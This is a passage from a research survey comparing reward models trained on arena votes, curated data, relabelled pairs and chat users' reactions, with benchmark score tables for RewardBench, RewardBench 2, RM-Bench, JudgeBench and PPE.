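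Researchers can work out limits for this ceiling when several people judge the same pairs. In a separate part of their study, Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, judge answers to the same questions. Two people agreed 81% of the time when neither called a tie. That puts the ceiling between 81%, if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 89%, if every pair is equally contested. GPT-4 agreed with these people 85% of the time. A scorer that usually picks the majority's choice will agree with individuals more often than they agree with one another, so GPT-4 could exceed 81% without having better judgement than theirs.

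No one can do this calculation for the arena because two people almost never judge the same pair. The best result on PPE is 68.6%, so the ceiling is at least about that high, but how much higher is unknown. A study could measure the ceiling by having ten or more people judge each of a few hundred arena pairs.

Careless votes lower the ceiling less than honest disagreement does. If a tenth of all votes are random, a ceiling of 75% falls only to 72.5%. Individual arena voters seem to differ a great deal. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study by Garbacea and colleagues that fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking of models to each of 115 arena voters. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.04 with the overall ranking, compared with 0.43 when the rankings used Elo, a different rating method. This large gap suggests that part of the apparent disagreement comes from trying to rank many models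 with one person's votes.

Shared tastes, unlike random errors, can change which scorer ranks highest. To reach the ceiling, a scorer must reproduce every preference that most voters share, including any preference for formatting or confidence its developer would rather not reward. A scorer that deliberately ignores these preferences will lose accuracy on PPE, and the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish that loss from one caused by poor judgement.

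### Testing writing quality with one vote per pair

Creative writing is a hard case for this yardstick because tastes differ so much. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) assembled a writing benchmark of 4,729 pairs from five sources. Four of the sources rely on professional or trained writers. The fifth, often called WQ-LMArena or WQ-Arena, has 1,959 pairs from the arena, each with one visitor's vote. To build this fifth set, they started from 100,000 samples and kept English conversations with a clear winner and answers of 100 to 2,000 words. Many of the remaining 7,981 pairs were not really creative writing, so they used GPT-4o to filter those out.

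Every system that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested did poorly on the arena pairs, scoring between 44% and 60%. Their own best reward model, trained on professional writers' edits of AI text, reached 74.3% on the whole benchmark and 80.6% on experts' rankings of short stories, but 51.0% on the arena votes. Training on professionals' edits did not help it predict what visitors preferred. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the crowd's judgements are broader and noisier.

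Researchers still use the arena pairs to test reward models trained on curated data, and scores have risen only to about 65%:

| Scorer | WQ-LMArena | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.3% | 82.1% |
| EnGRICH, based on Gemma 3 12B | 65.2% | 77.7% |
| o3 | 64.3% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 82.5% |

The EnGRICH figures come from Li and colleagues and the others from the RM-NLHF study. With 1,959 pairs, the margin of error is about two points, so the four models are practically tied on the arena votes. Chakrabarty and colleagues had measured o3 at 59.6% on the same benchmark, which suggests that the judging prompt matters more than the choice among these models.

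Such different models all stop near 65%, as one would expect if the votes themselves set the limit. Scores on HelpSteer3 are higher partly because its makers removed the most disputed pairs. Creative writing in general does not seem to be the obstacle, since GPT-5 reached 76.2% on LitBench, another test of creative writing. But the plateau is only indirect evidence that the votes set the limit. The models could also share a bias, such as a preference for polished prose that many visitors find dull. With a single vote per pair, a model with that bias would get the same score as one that has reached the limit set by the votes.

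## Benchmark scores: vote-trained and curated reward models compared

Benchmarks with predetermined correct answers test whether a scorer is right, which agreement with voters cannot show. On most of these benchmarks, and especially on RewardBench 2, reward models trained on curated data do better than those trained on arena votes. But most published scores come from models that differ in many ways besides their data. In the most nearly controlled comparison, training on arena votes produced the best agreement with arena voters, and the voters' dislike of refusals could explain most of the deficit on RewardBench 2.

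### What the benchmarks ask

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first RewardBench. It has 2,985 prompts on chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, each with a right and a wrong answer. A reward model passes a prompt if it scores the right answer higher, so random guessing gets about 50% right.

A scorer can pass many of these items without judging the content. Some chat items pair an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, so a scorer can choose correctly by recognising the stronger model's style. The mathematics items pair a reference solution with a language model's flawed one, and Lambert and colleagues warn that differences in format may reveal which is correct. The benchmark also reuses prompts from older public tests, which may have ended up in training data. To avoid rewarding a preference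 for length, Lambert and colleagues made the right answers about as long as the wrong ones, or shorter.

RewardBench no longer separates strong models well. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu et al.) found that gains on RewardBench from about 80% to over 90% did not consistently carry over to newer benchmarks. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the highest-ranked models were mostly variants of one another.

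*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Most items have one correct answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model passes only if it scores the correct answer highest, so random guessing gives 25%. In one item, the question is what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct answer is acute scalene. The three wrong answers are all "obtuse", based on the false claim that 80° is more than 90°.

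The total score is the unweighted average of the scores in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus (answering the question the user asked) and ties. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

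Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of the benchmark agreed more closely for their own models than for other developers' models. This suggests that some developers had fitted their models to the first version. Developers could also fit models to the second version. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 500 items from the second version to develop instructions for judges and tests the judges on the rest.

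*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) tests whether style distracts a reward model from small errors. In one example, the right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the right answer 4.48, the wrong answer 4.47 and a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66. Each of the roughly 1,300 prompts has three right and three wrong answers: a short one, a long one in plain text and a long one with Markdown. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, and in the "hard" ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

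*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) has 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one right and one wrong, so that style would reveal little about which was right. An LLM judge sees each pair in both orders and fails if its verdict changes, so a judge that guesses each time scores about 25%. A reward model that guesses scores 50%, because it rates each answer separately. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about five points.

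A reward model with a higher benchmark score does not always produce a better tuned model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers, and the quality of the picks correlated closely with the models' RewardBench 2 scores (0.87). With PPO, however, reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some high-scoring reward models hardly helped because their base model differed from the policy's.

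### Scores of finished reward models

The scores in the table come from Liu and colleagues, except for the last row, which comes from *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026). All scores are percentages. PPE Preference measures agreement with arena votes.

| Reward model | Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 50 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
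| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 2.4 million pairs, at most 1.4% arena votes | 87.6 | 53.4 | 62.1 | 67.1 | 59.4 |
| Starling-RM-34B | GPT-4 rankings | 80.8 | 45.5 | 62.8 | 67.1 | 63.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | About 77,000 curated pairs | 93.1 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | HelpSteer2 | 93.9 | 76.7 | 64.2 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 26 million relabelled pairs | 93.7 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
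| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 26 million relabelled pairs | 96.4 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| WildReward-8B (2026) | 186,000 reactions from chat users | 86.0 | – | 62.5 | 77.2 | 66.0 |

PairRM, which also had some votes in its training data, was the smallest model that Lambert and colleagues tested in 2024. It was not among the 20 best open models they listed, the lowest of which scored 72.1% on RewardBench. That score included older test sets at half weight, so it is not directly comparable with the scores in the table.

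On RewardBench 2, the first Skywork model and Nemotron lead InternLM2-7B by 18 and 23 points. On agreement with arena voters, they lead it by only 0.1 and 2.1 points. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads clearly on both.

Disagreement among voters shrinks the gaps between models' scores on PPE Preference. If 70% of visitors prefer the more popular answer, as in the earlier example, Nemotron's 2.1-point lead reflects a real advantage of about five points. InternLM2-7B and the first Skywork model have nearly equal scores, so any real difference between them must also be small.

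### Base model, size and age

The gap on RewardBench 2 may have little to do with arena votes, which were a tiny share of InternLM2-7B's training data. The models in the table also differ in several other ways.

The base model strongly affects a reward model's score. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same combined data but with different base models. One built on the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9% on RewardBench 2, and one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 72.8%. That 7.9-point difference is nearly half the gap between InternLM2-7B and the first Skywork model.

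Model size made less difference. With the same data, a version based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 76.1%, 3.3 points above the 8-billion version. InternLM2's own 20-billion version scored 56.3%, about three points above the 7-billion one.

Older curated models can also do badly by 2025 standards, even when they are large. Starling-RM-34B, which is nearly five times the size of InternLM2-7B, scored eight points lower on RewardBench 2 but agreed with arena voters slightly more often.

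Reward models trained on different curated sets can also differ in their strengths. Malik and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama 8B once on the Skywork set and once on about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The total scores were 70.5% and 69.4%, but the Skywork version scored 16 points higher on focus and 13 points lower on factuality. A developer who cares about one of these skills therefore can't rely on the total alone.

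### One reward model per dataset

Liu and colleagues came closer to a controlled test in an appendix, using the same method to train a separate reward model on each of 39 public datasets. Two of the datasets were the arena releases of 55,000 and 100,000 votes.

| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 55,000 votes | 75.0 | 54.3 | 67.1 | 64.0 | 55.6 | 62.8 |
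| Arena, 100,000 votes | 74.5 | 52.2 | 69.4 | 60.3 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | 83.7 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 55.9 | 66.3 | 61.1 |
| HelpSteer3 | 87.2 | 65.9 | 65.5 | 59.6 | 70.4 | 62.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 85.0 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 71.8 | 65.6 |
| All 39 sets combined | 79.5 | 65.8 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 70.2 | 64.0 |

The two arena sets scored highest of all 39 on agreement with arena voters, as one would expect if reward models learn the preferences voters share. The near tie in the previous table is therefore misleading, because a reward model trained only on votes predicts new votes better than one trained on HelpSteer3 or UltraFeedback.

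The model trained on 55,000 votes scored 64.0% on PPE Correctness, where a program checks the answers, and only one of the 39 sets did better. Training on votes therefore did not make the reward models poor at recognising correct answers in general. The model trained on the larger release agreed more closely with voters but scored lower on checkable answers. The two releases cover different conversations, so the extra votes may not explain the difference.

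In Liu and colleagues' runs on RewardBench 2, reward models trained on the arena sets scored only a little below those trained on HelpSteer2, but 10 to 14 points below those trained on HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. Differences in how the models judge refusals could account for most of the larger gap. In Malik and colleagues' scores by training set, the curated reward models got roughly 78–92% on safety, while Movva and colleagues' vote-trained model got 8.9%. Because safety is a sixth of the total, a difference that large would lower the total by 12 to 14 points. This is an estimate, since Liu and colleagues published only total scores.

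If the estimate is right, the result depends heavily on whether the benchmark's makers or the voters are right about refusals. In one safety item, the user asks for a guide to making a tattoo gun at home, and only a refusal is marked correct. Malik and colleagues say they tried to avoid questions that users might reasonably disagree on, but many people would probably prefer the guide, perhaps with advice on hygiene.

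Both arena sets were also among the six lowest on RM-Bench. Refusals may again be part of the reason, because safety is one of RM-Bench's four domains. Another possible reason is the voters' preference for long, formatted answers, which would mislead a scorer in the hard comparisons. The published averages don't show whether either one contributed, or how much.

The comparison has some gaps. The datasets differ greatly in size, and Liu and colleagues do not name the base model for these runs or explain how they handled ties. Most importantly, they do not say whether they removed PPE's prompts from the arena releases before training. Any overlap would inflate the arena-trained models' agreement with voters, but not their scores on the other benchmarks.

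### How Skywork-Reward-V2 relabels public pairs

The second Skywork series shows how much relabelling can achieve. Its Llama-based 8B model has the same base as the first Skywork model in the table, so neither the base nor the size explains its gains of 12 points on RewardBench 2 and 15 on agreement with voters. The main change was the data, which Liu and colleagues prepared as follows:

1. Language models describe each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good answer needs, and a guideline for choosing.
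2. Annotators use these descriptions to check some of the pairs. They must look up factual claims and have a language model run any code. Their labels form the "gold" set.
3. The researchers train a reward model on pairs that language models have labelled and test it on the gold set. For each gold pair, they then fetch similar pairs from the unchecked pool. They fetch eight if the reward model chose wrongly, and fewer the more confident it was in the right choice. At 70% confidence, for example, they fetch three.
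4. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar gold pairs as examples, and the researchers combine the verdicts. They go through this cycle eight times and collect about a million pairs.
5. Tens of millions of pairs remain, and no person checks these. The best reward model so far approves labels it agrees with, and language models decide the rest. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, helps to filter the labels.

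For an experimental model, the researchers reversed the labels of pairs that this process had discarded and added those pairs to the training data. RewardBench 2 accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.5%, and agreement with arena voters rose from 77.3% to 79.8%. Many of the discarded pairs were apparently useful comparisons with the wrong answer marked as better.

People reviewed a sample of the automatic stage's decisions and agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed. With two older Skywork reward models as the filter instead, agreement was only 71% and 60%.

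### Quality against quantity

In tests on an earlier pool of 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model. But about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the pool, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Filtering the training data improved scores much more when people helped check it. After eight rounds, reward models trained on the original labels averaged 72.2% across the benchmarks. Filtering with only language models and a reward model raised the average to 74.2%. The full process, which included human checking, raised it to 79.0%, or 83.0% with added pairs whose labels had been reversed.

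Liu and colleagues also varied what the annotators could use, starting each time from a reward model with an average score of 71.0%:

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Arena visitors are in roughly the same position as the first group, although they judge answers to their own questions and can look things up. That group's gain is too small to distinguish from chance, because differences between the sets of pairs used for the three conditions could alone change scores by up to 0.6 points. The full protocol did much better, which suggests that arena votes are weak training data for these benchmarks partly because nobody asks visitors to check anything, and not only because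 their tastes are unusual.

The benchmarks favour checked labels because most of them use questions with a right answer, and they give less information about matters of taste. Liu and colleagues also prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those an annotator could not decide on. They acknowledge that a fixed guideline may miss minority preferences.

The better reward model scores carried over to tuned models. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune Llama-3.1-8B and averaged its scores on four benchmarks that rely on LLM judges. The average was 33.2 before tuning, 31.6 after tuning with the first 8B Skywork reward model and 40.9 after tuning with the new one. No arena visitors compared these models, so the result does not show whether users would prefer them.

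### Checks for test leakage

Agreement of 77.3% with arena voters is surprisingly high, given that the best scorer in the 2024 study by Frick and colleagues reached 68.6% and the reward model trained directly on 100,000 votes reached 69.4%. Voters disagree with one another, which limits how high any model can score. If the new scores are sound, that limit must be at least about 80%, the experimental model's score. The limit could be lower if test questions leaked into the training data.

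Liu and colleagues first filtered for leaks by looking for 13 consecutive words in common. They then searched for shared sequences as short as five words, in the answers as well as the prompts, used a large Qwen model to set aside common phrases, and found no further leaks. But such searches can miss translated or reworded questions, and nearly half of PPE's arena prompts are not in English.

A private test gives some independent support. On human preferences the team had kept out of training, the Llama-based model agreed with people 81.2% of the time and GPT-4o 74.3%. The Llama-based model's lead on the arena votes is similar, at just under ten points. But people working with the same team may have judged the private test's pairs by the same standards as the training data, so the test does not rule out a leak in the arena data.

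The choice of base model also makes an unexplained difference. Training on the same 26 million pairs produced 77.3% agreement when the base model was Llama-3.1-8B, but only 70.6% when it was Qwen3-8B. The Qwen version still beats the reward models trained on votes alone, but by a much smaller margin. A cautious conclusion is that large-scale relabelling at least matches direct training on votes at predicting votes, and does far better on questions with a right answer.

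### WildReward: learning from users' reactions

Peng and colleagues tried another source of everyday feedback, WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. It has no votes, but a user's next message may show what they thought of an answer. For example, someone might write "that's wrong, the meeting is on Tuesday".

In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a language model, to sort the messages into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. They counted a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive and dropped the neutral level, which left about 186,000 answers graded from 1 to 4.

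WildReward needs no preference pairs. It estimates the probabilities that an answer deserves a grade above 1, above 2 and above 3, then adds them to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Because WildReward grades every answer on the same scale, its scores are easier to compare across prompts than scores from Bradley-Terry training.

The 8-billion-parameter WildReward and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B share a base model, so they can be compared fairly directly. Skywork leads by about eight points on RewardBench, JudgeBench and agreement with arena voters, but the two are almost equal on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, at 70.1% for Skywork and 69.7% for WildReward. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. People who try to use an answer may discover errors that a voter comparing two answers would miss.

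Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a form of DPO in which the model keeps generating new answers during training. Llama's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM was the reward model. The score barely changed when all the answers came from the untuned model.

WildChat users, like arena voters, react badly when a model refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to find cases where the refusal was justified, and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. They then tested the 4-billion-parameter version on RM-Bench pairs in which both answers had the same style.

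| Training data | Prefers refusing a harmful request | Prefers answering a harmless request that sounds alarming |
|---|---|---|
| With the 572 corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without them | 28.5% | 97.0% |

The corrections made the reward model much safer, as reversing 1,000 votes did for the arena model. They also made it worse at recognising harmless requests, which the experiment with reversed votes did not measure. Part of the change may be chance, since leaving out a different set of labels, unrelated to refusals, lowered the first figure to 68.3%. Still, a few hundred labels can apparently shift a reward model from complying too readily to refusing too often, so developers who correct for users' dislike of refusals need to test both harmful and harmless requests.
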